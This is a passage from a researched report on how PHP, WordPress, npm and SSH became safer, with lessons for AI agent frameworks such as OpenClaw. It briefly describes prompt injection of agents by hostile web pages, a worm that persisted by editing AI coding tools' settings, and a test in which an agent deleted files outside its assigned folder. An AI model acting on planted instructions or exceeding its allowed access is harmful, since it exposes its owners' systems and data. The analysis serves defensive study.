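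PHP's *ext/mysql deprecation* records that the developers began a formal discussion in July 2011, put a warning in the manual in June 2012, and voted 25 to 12 that December to have PHP itself display warnings. The opponents had good reasons. The newest versions of WordPress and Plesk, a control panel that hosting companies use, still needed the old functions. Thousands of tutorials taught them, and nobody knew how many hosts offered the replacements. One opponent said that the extension wasn't broken, since careful programmers had used it safely for years. Much the same argument had appeared in the PHP manual about register_globals.

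In January 2015, PHP's developers voted on what to drop from PHP 7. They were almost unanimous on most items, but 12 of 40 voted to keep the old database functions (PHP RFC Watch, *Remove deprecated functionality in PHP 7*). PHP 7 came out that December without those functions.

| PHP feature | What was wrong with it | First official step against it | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| register_globals | Visitors could set a script's variables | Off by default, 2002 | 2012 |
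| Safe mode | Protected files at the wrong level | Deprecated, 2009 | 2012 |
| Magic quotes | Altered all input, needed or not | Deprecated, 2009 | 2012 |
| Old database functions | Couldn't separate commands from data | Warning in the manual, 2012 | 2015 |

The old habits outlasted these dates, because removing a feature from the newest PHP does nothing for a server that still runs an old version. Removing features can even keep people on the old version. Opponents of the 2012 vote warned that each round of removals made upgrading harder for anyone with existing code, and an owner who delays an upgrade also misses its security fixes.

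### How plugins made WordPress large and leaky

WordPress, a program for running blogs and websites, did more than any other to keep PHP popular. Its share of all websites grew from 13.1% in 2011 to 23.3% in 2015, 35.2% in 2020 and 43.2% in 2025, according to figures from the survey company W3Techs quoted in HostAdvice's *WordPress Statistics for 2026*. By 11 August 2026 it had slipped to 41.1%, or 59.1% of the sites whose publishing system W3Techs could identify (W3Techs, *Usage statistics and market share of WordPress*, 2026). GravityKit, which sells WordPress plugins, notes in *WordPress market share 2026* (2026) that another large dataset, HTTP Archive, gives about 30% because it measures something different. By either measure, WordPress is far ahead of every rival.

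Plugins are a large part of the attraction. An owner who wants a booking form or an online shop installs one instead of hiring a programmer. W3Techs found the page-design plugin Elementor on 31.4% of WordPress sites and the shop plugin WooCommerce on 19.8%. In WordPress' *Protect The Shire* (2026), co-founder Matt Mullenweg counted more than 78,000 plugins and themes (which control a site's appearance) in the official directory. Together, the plugins had over 400 million installations. Sixty-nine plugins each ran on more than a million sites, and many of those came from a single developer.

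A plugin is PHP code that runs inside the site with much the same power as WordPress itself, so a flaw in a contact form plugin can give an attacker control of the whole site. According to Website Rating's *WordPress Plugin Security Risks*, which quotes the security company Patchstack, researchers reported 11,334 new flaws in 2025, up from 7,966 in 2024. Of the 2025 flaws, 91% were in plugins and only two flaws were in the core, the program that every site shares.

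The imbalance comes partly from the number of plugins. Spread over 78,000 plugins and themes, 11,334 flaws come to about one for every seven, so the average plugin had fewer reported flaws than the core did. But an owner with 20 average plugins would have had about three flaws in them that year, each from a different author with a different attitude to fixing things. The core is a single program, and Mullenweg writes that several people review every change to it. Once the directory had accepted a plugin, its author could publish updates immediately without such review.

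Reports of new flaws have continued at a similar pace. Wordfence (2026), which sells a WordPress firewall, recorded 201 new flaws in 171 plugins and nine themes in the last full week of June 2026. That rate would produce about 10,500 a year, slightly below Patchstack's total for 2025, though the two companies keep separate lists.

Whether a fix exists matters more to an owner. Patchstack's *Security analysis and insights from 2025* reports that 46% of the year's flaws had no fix from the developer when they became public, which would be about 5,200 flaws. Wordfence's *Quarterly WordPress Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) found 747 flaws still unfixed at the end of March 2026. Patchstack concludes that owners can't rely on plugin updates for security. Its count is probably sound, but the advice suits its business because it sells a service that blocks attacks on unfixed flaws. Paying for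 plugins doesn't solve the problem either, since Patchstack found three times as many flaws known to be under attack in paid plugins and themes as in free ones.

Some flaws are in very popular plugins. In *Two major security flaws are affecting more than six million WordPress websites*, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in September that attackers had already used the two flaws in more than 440,000 attacks.

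### Updates that install themselves

WordPress added one-click upgrades in 2008, but site owners still had to start them manually. Mullenweg (2013) announced in *WordPress 3.7 “Basie”* that most sites would apply maintenance and security updates automatically in the background. By then, WordPress already ran between an eighth and a quarter of the web.

The developers limited the risk of automatic updates. WordPress' *Automatic Core Updates, an update* (2013) explains that by default a site would move from 3.7 to 3.7.1, a small security release, but not to 3.8, which might change how things worked and break a plugin. According to WordPress' *New plugin*, the developers planned to watch a few hours of manual updates to the first such release, then tell about 1% of sites to update and steadily raise the percentage. They could also send the same fix to older versions, so that owners who had postponed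 a big upgrade still got it. WP Tavern's *WordPress 3.7 Released* reported no critical failures with the new updater.

When PHP's developers made something safer, each programmer had to change old code or stay on an old version. WordPress's small releases, by contrast, required no work from site owners, and they seldom broke anything because they contained little besides the fix.

When a flaw is severe, WordPress's security team forces an update on affected sites. It did this in June 2022 for Ninja Forms, a plugin with more than a million installations, and a year later for Jetpack, on five million sites. According to TechRadar's *WordPress force installs update on 5 million sites following security worry*, Jetpack's developers patched every version since 2.0, so sites could get the fix without moving to the latest version.

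The hardest test so far came on 17 July 2026, when the security team fixed two flaws in WordPress core that together let an outsider take over a site without a password. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) calls this the first critical flaw of its type in the core in nearly a decade. CybelAngel's *4 Things we Learned About WP2Shell This Week* says the flaw was found with the help of an AI model. WordPress forced the fix on the affected versions. Attackers were trying the flaw about 90 minutes after the fix came out, according to *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026) from UT Austin RSOC, a university security centre.

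Eye Security's *wp2shell defenders guide* says that the forced update "very likely protected you", but Eye Security hadn't checked how far it reached sites where the owner or host had disabled automatic updates. Canadian Web Hosting scanned its own servers and found about 95% of WordPress installations unaffected. That figure slightly overstates the update's effect, because versions before 6.8 never had the flaw. The rest included copies that owners had forgotten, such as old backups and sites in a deleted-files folder, where no automatic update would run. Attackers were certainly taking over unpatched sites, since UT Austin RSOC reports that the security company watchTowr found more than 100 hidden administrator accounts on its decoy sites. But nobody has published a count of the sites taken over, so the size of the update's benefit is unknown.

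A forced update also can't clean a site that attackers have already compromised, and it covers only WordPress. In October 2026, PHP's developers issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws in the language. Koudal told owners in *WordPress security warnings* that updating WordPress would not help, because whoever runs the server has to update PHP.

In August 2026, 7.4% of WordPress sites, or about 3% of all websites, were still running version 5 or older, according to W3Techs. Over half of all WordPress sites had moved to version 7.0 within two weeks of its release that spring.

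### Reviewing plugins, and then their updates

WordPress has people review and approve each new plugin before listing it, which ClawHub doesn't attempt for skills. Volunteers do much of this work, and companies that earn money from WordPress pay for a good part of it. The Plugins Team's posts, including WordPress' *Automated security review for plugin releases*, credit seven sponsors with more than 12,000 reviews of new plugins in 2025. Awesome Motive, SiteGround and Hostinger did most of them. This sponsorship is probably the best argument for expecting popular software to become safer, since hosting companies had no reason to pay for reviewing an obscure system's plugins.

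AI coding tools still nearly overwhelmed the reviewers. Authors submitted 100 to 150 plugins a week in 2024 and about 700 a week in May 2026. The queue grew from about 300 plugins in early February to 1,050 in mid-April. After three new reviewers joined, the team cleared it within weeks, and in May it completed nearly 3,000 first reviews, compared with about 1,100 a year earlier. The team used AI checks but says they support reviewers rather than replace them. ClawHub's intake in March was nearly nine times that of WordPress's record month, so reviewing ClawHub the same way would take several times as many people.

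Reviewing a plugin once doesn't ensure that later versions are safe, and automatic updates distribute malicious versions as efficiently as good ones. HostingAdvice's *WordPress Adds AI Plugin Reviews, Slowing Auto-Updates by 24 Hours* describes two cases from April 2026. In one, malicious code hidden in 31 plugins gave attackers access to more than 20,000 sites. In the other, a paid plugin with over 800,000 installations sent out a corrupted update for six hours before anyone noticed. Mullenweg mentions plugin authors who sold good plugins without knowing that the buyer had bad intentions. Since October 2024, anyone who can publish a plugin update has needed two-factor login, according to WordPress' *Plugin Check and 2FA Now Mandatory For New Plugin Submissions* (2024). This protects against stolen passwords, but not against a malicious buyer who owns the account.

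On 5 June 2026, WordPress therefore began holding every plugin release, at first for up to 24 hours and now for six, while AI models and a malware scanner examine the changes. On 28 July the scan caught a backdoor, a hidden way in for an attacker, in an update to a plugin with about 20,000 installations. No site received the update through WordPress's update system, but a person still had to close the plugin. Since September, a high risk score has blocked a release automatically (Pogorelec, 2026, *WordPress adds automated security checks to block risky plugin releases*). The July catch shows that the check can work, but the Plugins Team hasn't published how many backdoors it misses or how many honest releases it stops.

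The delay also holds back fixes. Patchstack, as quoted by DEV Community, put the median time from a flaw's disclosure to the first mass attacks at five hours for heavily targeted flaws, which is shorter than the six-hour delay. A plugin's developer can get round this by releasing the fix first and describing the flaw later. The developer of Burst Statistics released a fix on 12 May 2026, and Wordfence disclosed the flaw two days later. Attacks began the same day, and according to Daily Security Review's *Burst Statistics CVE-2026-8181 Draws 7,400 Attacks in 24 Hours*, 115,000 of the plugin's 200,000 sites were still exposed. In that case, site owners' slowness to update did far more harm than a six-hour delay would have. The delay would help attackers more if they could work out the flaw from the fix, as they did in July.

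### What agents could take from this

Most of OpenClaw's recorded flaws are ordinary coding mistakes with ordinary fixes, and an automatic update channel would probably help with those as much as it has helped WordPress. WordPress can update sites without asking because its security releases change so little and because its developers also fix older versions. But OpenClaw's frequent releases mixed new features, fixes and changed defaults. An owner who accepted all of them automatically in March would have seen their agent's behavior change more than once. To do what WordPress does, the project would have to maintain separate security releases, adding work for maintainers who already can't read most of what people send them.

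The update channel would also be a tempting target. A corrupted WordPress plugin update can take over websites, while a corrupted OpenClaw update could run commands on hundreds of thousands of personal computers. A waiting period with automated checks seems worth copying from the start rather than after the first incident.

Prompt injection is harder to fix. It closely resembles SQL injection, because in both an outsider's text is obeyed as a command. Prepared statements prevent SQL injection when used correctly, because they keep the command and the text apart. Nobody has built an equivalent for language models. The markers that OpenClaw puts around untrusted content are closer to magic quotes, but they are less reliable, because a database always processes a backslash as intended and a model only usually follows a marker. Newer models may follow the markers more often, but an owner who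 installs every update on the day of release will still have an agent that a well-written web page can sometimes manipulate.

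## npm, Deno and SSH: when a safer rival loses and when it wins

A WordPress owner chooses each plugin on a site, but a programmer who installs one JavaScript package from npm usually gets dozens of others with it, because package authors build on one another's work. An attacker who controls any one of those packages can reach everyone whose software depends on it. Ryan Dahl, who created Node.js, the program that runs most JavaScript outside web browsers, later offered a stricter replacement called Deno, but most programmers stayed with Node.js. People did leave insecure products for a safer one in the 1990s, when SSH replaced Telnet and rlogin as the usual way to log in to a remote computer.

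### Free publication and tiny packages

Anyone with an account could publish to npm with a single command. Nobody reviewed the code, and authors didn't have to show where it came from. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) credits this openness with much of npm's growth from its start in 2010 to more than 800,000 packages in February 2019.

Many npm packages do very little. Each one saves a programmer a few minutes but requires trusting another stranger's code. *Understanding npm Developers' Practices, Challenges, and Recommendations for Secure Package Development* (Peruma, Choy and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which trivial packages made up 16.8% of npm. Developers considered them convenient and reliable, although fewer than half included tests.

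Zimmermann and colleagues found that the core of Spring, a popular Java web framework, brought in ten other packages, while Express.js, its JavaScript counterpart, brought in 47. Someone who installed the average npm package was trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. If each maintainer independently had a one in a thousand chance of losing control of an account in a given year, the user would face about a 4% chance that at least one of them did (1 − 0.999³⁹).

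Any of those packages could read files and use the network, because Node.js gave a package the same access as the program that used it. OpenClaw's skills have the same problem in an ordinary installation. The risk on npm was also concentrated in a few accounts. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that vetting about 140 of the more than 150,000 maintainers would halve the danger from stolen accounts.

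### Left-pad, event-stream and Shai-Hulud

In March 2016 the programmer Azer Koçulu lost a dispute with the company Kik over a package name. BTW Media, summarising npm's own account, reports that he then withdrew 273 packages, including left-pad, a few lines of code that pad text to a given length. Software builds failed for about two and a half hours until npm restored it. More than 5,000 packages depended on left-pad directly or through others, according to *An Empirical Comparison of Dependency Network Evolution in Seven Software Packaging Ecosystems* (2017). That was over 2% of npm's packages, and some of their maintainers hadn't known they used it. The builds failed because npm let authors withdraw code other people relied on, not because of an attack, and npm soon restricted such withdrawals.

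In the 2018 event-stream attack, a stranger persuaded the package's maintainer to share publishing rights, then removed the maintainer and became the only owner. Users kept receiving updates under a name they trusted. The attacker didn't steal a password, so two-factor login wouldn't have stopped the attack, just as it can't stop a malicious buyer of a WordPress plugin.

In September 2025, a worm (a malicious program that spreads by itself) called Shai-Hulud spread through npm. NCSC New Zealand's *Widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025) describes how it searched a developer's computer for passwords and access keys, then logged in to npm as that developer and added itself to their packages. It spread from one maintainer's account to more than 500 packages, according to VentureBeat. The worm depended on permanent keys that developers had left on their machines so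 that software could publish without a person present.

### What npm changed, and how attackers responded

GitHub, which owns npm, had already built a way to publish without those keys. Many projects publish through a workflow, a series of automated steps that runs on a server. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) announced in July that npm could recognise a project's workflow and give it a short-lived credential, so there would be no permanent key to steal. Releases published this way also carry provenance, a signed record of the workflow that built them.

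The best figures on uptake come from *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), which found provenance on 51.4% of popular npm packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones. The samples included only packages with at least four releases since April 2024. In one sample, covering npm and four other registries, only 13.7% of the random candidates met that requirement, so the share of all npm packages with provenance is probably much lower.

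Two-factor login is more common. Peruma and colleagues surveyed 75 npm developers in 2025, and 60 of them used it for their npm accounts. The researchers had emailed 1,000 developers, and those who answered a survey about security probably care more about it than the rest. When asked what made security difficult, 49 of the 75 mentioned lack of time.

The compromise of axios, a package that many JavaScript programs use to fetch data from the web, showed the limits of an optional protection. On 31 March 2026 an attacker took over its lead maintainer's npm account and published two malicious versions, which stayed up for about three hours, according to Datadog Security Labs. The project normally used trusted publishing, but the attacker published from the account, and anyone who checked would have seen that the new versions had no provenance. npm accepted them because it doesn't require provenance,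 even from packages that have always had it.

Later attackers used the protected route. In May, according to Akamai, they hijacked the release workflow of TanStack, a family of tools for building web pages, and published through npm's trusted system. Unit 42 found at least 32 compromised Red Hat packages on 1 June and traced the compromise to an employee's GitHub account.

The ChainDrop worm began in early August with the release workflow of a package called keyv. *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026), a Russian news report, counts 2,212 malicious versions of 444 packages. The worm also added itself to the settings of Claude Code and GitHub Copilot to persist on infected machines. Nearly all the installs in the title of *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) come from three packages, which together have about 450 million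 downloads a week. Many of those downloads are automated, so there were far fewer victims than installs.

Santos-Grueiro also examined 1,654 npm packages that attackers had compromised since April 2023. Only 17.5% had used provenance or trusted publishing beforehand, though the true rate is uncertain (6.5% to 43.9%) because a few campaigns hit many packages at once. The rest had no earlier record to compare a suspicious release with. Attackers also published 119 malicious versions through projects' own trusted workflows, where such a comparison would have shown nothing wrong.

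A stricter rule can block good releases. pnpm, a rival program for installing npm packages, has an optional setting that refuses any version with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier one. With this setting on, the newest versions of 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages wouldn't install. One release, a genuine security fix that a maintainer had published by hand, caused 14 of the 16 failures. The rule flagged 17 of 41 malicious releases from known attacks, but the attackers could have got 15 of those 17 past it by adding evidence of their own.

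Waiting before installing new releases worked better. The 41 releases had stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, so refusing anything less than a day old would have kept out 36 of them. The delay helps only if somebody else finds the malware in the meantime, but automated scanners can do that without any users installing it. pnpm has used a one-day wait by default since April 2026.

### How a rival moved npm's defaults

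For sixteen years, npm let packages run code on a computer while it installed them. Some packages need this to finish setup, but worms used it to start before anyone had run the software. According to the blogger Robert, who checked the release dates, pnpm turned these install scripts off by default in January 2025 and npm did so in July 2026. In *Thank you, Deno*, Clarke (2026) says people inside npm argued for the change throughout his time there, and he thinks npm made it only once enough rivals had. Clarke now builds one of those rivals, vlt, so he has a stake in that explanation, and the recent worms may have mattered just as much.

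npm prepared its users more carefully than OpenClaw did before its short-lived stricter default of March 2026. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) gave about a month's notice and described warnings in an earlier version that listed what would stop working. Programmers could approve the packages they trusted, and npm saved the list with the project. But the new default protects only people who have upgraded. ChainDrop's packages started through an install script less than a month after npm 12 came out, and computers with older versions would have run it.

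Other changes also reached users automatically. GitHub now freezes influential npm accounts for 72 hours after their email address is changed. The axios attacker had changed the account's address before publishing, so the freeze would probably have stopped that attack. A more careful attacker could avoid changing the address.

The strongest protection, staged publishing, is still optional. GitHub introduced it in May, and it holds a release until a maintainer approves it with a second login step, so a hijacked workflow can't publish on its own. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) reports that the moderate changes arrive by default, while staged and trusted publishing are opt-in and unevenly adopted. It also reports that npm has declined for a decade to have authors sign their own packages, on the grounds that this would deter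 contributors. Signing wouldn't have stopped every attack in this history, but npm clearly put growth ahead of a security measure by declining it.

Gaps in the tools caused some of the uneven uptake. Until September 2026, an npm package could have only one trusted workflow, so maintainers who used separate workflows for test and finished versions had to find a workaround or keep a permanent key, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026).

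### Deno as a test

At a conference in 2018, Dahl listed what he would do differently if he were starting Node.js again, and announced Deno. A Deno program can't read files or use the network unless the user allows it. The user can, for example, let a program read only one folder and contact only one website. In *Deno is joining Cloudflare*, Willison (2026) calls this his favourite feature of Deno.

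Deno also did without npm, and programmers loaded other people's code straight from web addresses. Clarke recalls that he and other npm veterans liked the permissions but objected to loading code this way, because whoever controls an address can change or remove the code there. Left-pad had shown what happens when code disappears, and with web addresses there would be no central registry to restore it. So Deno's first design was safer because it limited what a program could reach, but its way of loading code was arguably no safer than npm's. Deno's documentation now recommends registries for much the same reasons its critics gave.

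Deno 1.0 came out in 2020 without built-in support for npm packages. Two years later another newcomer, Bun, promised speed and the ability to run existing npm packages. About six weeks after Bun's first release, Deno's developers announced that they would support npm packages too. They completed that support with Deno 2 in October 2024. Roughly six months later, they reported that Deno's monthly users had more than doubled.

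Permissions stayed strict after that change, so the growth suggests that missing packages had put people off more than permission settings had. Even so, Deno stayed small. In the *State of JS 2025* survey, 90% of respondents used Node.js, 21% used Bun and 11% used Deno, and many used more than one (InfoQ, 2026). People who answer JavaScript surveys are probably keener than most to try new tools, so Deno's share in ordinary companies was likely lower.

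On 9 October 2026, Deno announced that its team was joining the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. The team will issue fixes for another year and then stop developing the program, though others may continue it. Willison quotes Dahl's explanation that the need to behave exactly like Node.js had taken over the project: "Marginal performance or UX or security benefits are not enough."

Kitson Kelly, the company's third employee, had opposed compatibility with Node.js because he thought it would take too much of the team's time. In *The Demise of Deno* (2026), he writes that Dahl thought Deno's survival depended on it, and that he now sees Dahl's warning as prescient. Deno had too little to offer without npm packages, but supporting them left it too similar to Node.js. Network effects explain the first problem but not the second, because compatibility had made switching much easier.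 Kelly also suspects that the company was running out of money when many employees left in March. A better-funded Deno might have lasted longer, though the faster growth of Bun, a newer rival, suggests that programmers cared more about speed and compatibility than about permissions.

Clarke argues that Deno's ideas caught on even though Deno didn't beat Node.js. Since 2018, Node.js has gained built-in testing, support for TypeScript (a stricter form of JavaScript) and a permission system. Clarke doubts that its developers would have added these as quickly without competition. Several of these features already had supporters within the Node.js project, so it is hard to say how much Deno contributed.

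Node.js gained its own permission system in April 2023, and its developers declared it stable in January 2025. It can turn network access on or off but can't yet limit a program to particular websites. More importantly, a Node.js program still starts with full access unless someone turns the restrictions on. Dahl could make Deno deny access by default because it had no existing programs to break, but the same change would break a great many Node.js programs. Programmers who know about the risk can now protect themselves without switching to Deno, but Deno's most important safety idea, the strict default, still reaches only the few people who use Deno.

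### Why SSH replaced Telnet

Telnet and rlogin let people log in to a remote computer and run commands on it. Both sent passwords unencrypted, so anyone who could watch the traffic could read them. Many users didn't know this, according to Linux Today's *Daemon News*. In 1995 someone stole passwords from a Finnish university's network, and a researcher there, Tatu Ylönen, wrote SSH, which encrypts the whole session. SSH had about 20,000 users by the end of that year and about two million by the end of 2000.

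In *How and Why More Secure Technologies Succeed in Legacy Markets*, Rosasco and Larochelle (2003) tried to explain SSH's success. SSH was a drop-in replacement for rlogin and its companion programs, so users could do the same tasks in much the same way. It also automated the settings that people had previously had to adjust each time they ran a program on a distant computer and wanted its windows on their own screen. These people had a reason to switch even if they never thought about security.

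Network effects were weak as well. Most users logged in to only a few computers, so they needed SSH on those few and didn't care what the rest of the world used. Once an administrator had installed it on a computer, everyone with an account there could use it.

Administrators also had good reason to install SSH. A single stolen password could give an attacker control of a machine that many people shared, and the administrator would have to clean up. Administrators therefore bore much of the harm from a bad choice, unlike the developers of a personal agent. Password theft from networks wasn't necessarily common, Rosasco and Larochelle note, but administrators knew that SSH encrypted passwords. An owner comparing two agents can't be as sure how either will handle hidden instructions.

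A patent on SSH's encryption method and American limits on exporting encryption software slowed its adoption at first. Its original company also tightened the licence. A free version, OpenSSH, appeared in 1999, and many Unix systems could include it once the patent had expired and the export rules had loosened. Because the protocol was open, more than a dozen compatible programs existed for different kinds of computer, and switching to SSH didn't tie anyone to one supplier.

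The best part of the paper is its comparison with FTP, an old way of copying files that had the same flaw as Telnet. SSH came with secure replacements for FTP, but in 2003 most people still used FTP. The replacements weren't compatible with it, offered no new convenience and came in several competing versions with few graphical programs. A stolen FTP password also usually exposed only one person's files, while a stolen Telnet password could expose the whole machine. Administrators had the same encryption available for both tasks at the same time, so its quality can't explain why they replaced Telnet but mostly kept FTP.

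| Condition | SSH against Telnet and rlogin | Secure copying against FTP, 2003 | Deno against Node.js |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing work carried over | Yes | Only partly | No in 2020, mostly by late 2024 |
| Advantage besides security | Remote windows opened automatically | None | Built-in tools, TypeScript |
| Who bore the cost of a break-in | Mostly the administrators who chose | Mostly individual users | Programmers, their employers and customers |
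| Result | Replaced its rivals | FTP remained common | 11% of surveyed developers, against 90% |

Being a drop-in replacement evidently isn't enough for a safer rival to win, because Deno was close to being one by 2024. Deno also had advantages besides security, but Node.js was copying them while Deno caught up on compatibility. Telnet didn't acquire SSH's advantages in the same way. Three cases can't show which condition matters most, but they suggest that a safer product needs an advantage that its users notice every day and the leader can't easily copy. A hardened agent such as NanoClaw has to offer such an advantage to owners who are usually their own administrators.

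### The products that histories leave out

PHP, WordPress and npm all became popular first and safer later. These cases don't show that neglecting security helps a product win, because people choose them because the products won, and few people write histories of insecure products that failed.

Suppose that 1,000 new tools appear, 900 with careless security and 100 with careful security, and that 2% of each group become popular, giving 18 careless winners and two careful ones. Anyone who studied only the winners would find that 90% were careless, although security had made no difference. Even if careful tools were twice as likely to succeed, with 4% becoming popular, careless ones would still make up 18 of the 22 winners. To learn whether carelessness helps, a researcher would need to know how many tools of each kind had failed, but nobody keeps a list of failed tools, which would include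 AutoGPT and its many forgotten imitators.

The histories of safer products are selective too. Rosasco and Larochelle call SSH one of the "rare successes" of its kind, so they chose it because it was unusual. Their comparison with FTP partly corrects for this by including a failure. People can also forget cases where the safer product won. SSH replaced Telnet so thoroughly that few people now think of Telnet as a popular product that lost to a safer one, while npm's troubles make the news several times a year.

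Looking at every serious contender in a single market can reduce the bias. This is nearly possible for programs that run JavaScript outside the browser, because there have been only a few. Deno, the strictest newcomer, did worse than Bun, which put speed first. But Bun remained far behind Node.js, with 21% of surveyed developers against 90%, even though it ran npm packages from the start and didn't ask users to manage permissions. Node.js was about nine years old when Dahl announced Deno, so much of Deno's failure may reflect how hard it is to displace any established product. That lesson applies less to personal agents, where Hermes Agent overtook OpenClaw within six months of OpenClaw's first surge.

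## Two ways to add safety: repair the popular framework or build a safer rival

Node.js's developers added some of Deno's protections to a program that people already used, and Deno never won many users. People are now trying both approaches with agents. OpenClaw's maintainers have been repairing it since January 2026 with help from several large companies. Other developers have built rivals such as NanoClaw, which isolates the agent from the start. NVIDIA's NemoClaw combines the two approaches by putting protections around OpenClaw.

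### Who came to help

OpenClaw became popular before many people were auditing its security. In mid-February 2026, Fort wrote in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* that very few people were auditing the program, which had 200,000 GitHub stars. AISLE is a security company whose AI system had found 15 flaws in OpenClaw in a couple of weeks, so it had a reason to emphasize how little auditing others were doing. But Suwansathit and colleagues counted 73 advisories by about that time, a fair number for a program that had been famous for three weeks.

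By 30 April the help was much larger, according to OpenClaw. The project had joined GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund. NVIDIA had contributed engineers' time, and Tencent had assigned full-time maintainers and set up a direct line to its own security team. Atlassian, which makes software for office teams, had pressed for better audit records and password handling. OpenAI gave the project free use of its models and a tool that searches code for flaws. This is Steinberger's own account and it gives no sums, but the maintainer list from May does include people from NVIDIA, Tencent and OpenAI.

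Part of the help went into handling reports. The maintainers had by then closed 746 as invalid, and those alone would have taken about 370 hours at half an hour each. In response, the project wrote a policy on what counts as a flaw, so that maintainers could close bad reports by pointing to it. It also moved features out of the main program into plugins, which reduces the code every user has to trust. Two people now share releases, which used to depend on Steinberger alone, and automated tests run at each step.

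In May, OpenClaw described a way to stop old mistakes from coming back. After fixing a flaw, the maintainers can write a rule that recognises the same faulty pattern, and the rules run on every proposed change. There were 148 rules by then. The method suits OpenClaw's history, since thirteen of its advisories described versions of a single mistake about display names.

### The Trail of Bits audit

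OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a programme the company started in June to find and fix flaws in widely used open software. Engineers first ask a project's maintainers what they need, then use OpenAI's models to search the code. Before the maintainers see a finding, people at Trail of Bits, a security firm, reproduce it, check it against the project's documentation, remove duplicates and correct the severity.

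The participants named at the launch included the Python language and cURL, a tool for transferring data, but not OpenClaw. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* reports that in the first week the firm worked on 19 projects and opened 64 pull requests, of which maintainers merged 37. The initiative's later audit of OpenClaw confirmed 24 flaws, with two rated high severity, 16 medium, six low and none critical. These details are second-hand, from ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of OpenClaw's own recap.

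OpenClaw's maintainers fixed every issue that needed action in version 2.0 and also in 2026.7.33, an older long-term support version that still receives fixes. Owners could therefore get the repairs without installing the largest upgrade in the project's history, an option WordPress site owners have had for years.

About 8% of the flaws found in the audit were rated high or critical, compared with about a third of OpenClaw's earlier advisories. Researchers may already have found the worst flaws, or the auditors may have set a higher bar for those ratings than the maintainers and GitHub's reviewers had. The counts are consistent with either explanation.

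The types of flaw are less reassuring. Some permissions got lost when one request led to several steps. Some checks failed because OpenClaw had more than one internal name for the same thing, and in other cases it checked one resource and then acted on another. Suwansathit and colleagues had found much the same problem in the spring, with each part of the program applying its own rules about whom to trust.

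Audits also miss some flaws. Trail of Bits quotes a maintainer whose project had been audited the year before, and the programme still found nine new flaws there in four days. Auditors who work from a project's own rules look for places where the software breaks them. OpenClaw's rules don't usually count prompt injection by itself as a flaw, so such an audit may miss it.

### What version 2.0 changed

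OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* release notes list well over a hundred fixes to approvals and permissions alone. Most of them make a permission apply to one exact thing. If someone edits a script after the owner approves it, OpenClaw compares it with the approved version and won't run it on the old approval. The comparison doesn't cover other programs the script relies on, which may have changed since the approval.

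New installations are also harder to leave open to strangers. *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the set-up program now stops if it would put OpenClaw on a network without a login. If this check had existed in January, it would probably have prevented many of the exposed Gateways that scanners found that winter.

Version 2.0 did not change the most important default. Commands an agent runs for its owner still run directly on the machine, without approval prompts, according to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* as it stood in September. Version 2.0 does have a sandbox for untrusted code, but OpenClaw uses it to prepare code from outside contributors.

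| Protection in version 2.0 | Default | Limit that the developers acknowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for the agent's commands | Off | Any folder the owner shares with it is exposed |
| Approval before a command runs | Off | Approving a script doesn't cover other programs it uses |
| Login for a Gateway that other machines can reach | Required | People who share a Gateway aren't protected from one another |
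| Review of an outside plugin's permissions | On for new installations | Plugins that were already enabled keep their access |
| Labels on text from the web | On | Hostile text can still influence the model |

A user's test in the autumn had the result you would expect from these defaults. ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw's Security Boundaries* (2026), another AI-generated summary, describes the test, which used a September release on a Mac mini. The agent read, changed and deleted files outside its assigned folder. The model refused one request to create a file there, but the software would not have blocked it. OpenClaw's built-in security check did warn the owner that the sandbox was off. One person ran the test with one small model, so it shows that this can happen but is little evidence of how often.

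### Secrets that the model doesn't see

Version 2.0 also introduced a Secret Store for passwords and access keys. If the restaurant's booking service requires a key, the owner can save it as Protected and name the service's address. The model then works with a placeholder, and OpenClaw substitutes the real key when it sends the request to that address. This defends against one common kind of leak, because planted text can't make the model repeat a key it has never seen.

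OpenClaw doesn't encrypt the store and relies on the computer's file permissions to protect it. Encryption would help if someone stole the disk or a backup. It would do less against the agent itself, because OpenClaw would need ready access to the decryption key, and by default the agent's commands run on the same machine as the Gateway. A command triggered by planted text could probably read the store directly.

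Commands run in the sandbox can't see the store, but the substitution doesn't work for commands in containers. The owner then has to give the container the real key, for example as a setting that programs inside can read. So an owner can hide the key from the model or hide the rest of the computer from the agent's commands, but can't easily do both for the same command. In May, OpenClaw also noted that plain-text passwords still worked and that the safer method was optional for each password.

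### A separate edition for companies

Companies need more than a personal assistant offers, and many ban OpenClaw. The OpenClaw Foundation has responded with a separate product. Lin (2026) announced it in *OpenClaw Enterprise* on 29 September as free software that an organisation runs on its own servers. OpenAI started the project and gave it to the foundation, and Red Hat and NVIDIA have since helped develop it.

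Enterprise strictly separates trusted from untrusted work. It adds sandboxing, finer permissions and a language model that reviews what agents do. Companies can replace the sandbox, the model or the agent software with their own. Lin considered it ready for internal pilots and expected version 1.0 before the end of the year. Red Hat and OpenAI were already trying it.

Lin also quotes an OpenAI engineer praising Androidclaw, an internal agent that can diagnose a fault, write a fix and merge it into the company's code. An attacker who manipulated that agent could do a lot of damage without leaving its sandbox. The project aims to make agents safe "without nerfing their capabilities", so the tension between safety and capability will remain.

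Until Enterprise is finished, most people who run OpenClaw get the personal edition and its defaults. Enterprise may make those defaults less likely to change, because the customers with the most power to demand strict settings will have their own version.

### How NanoClaw isolates an agent

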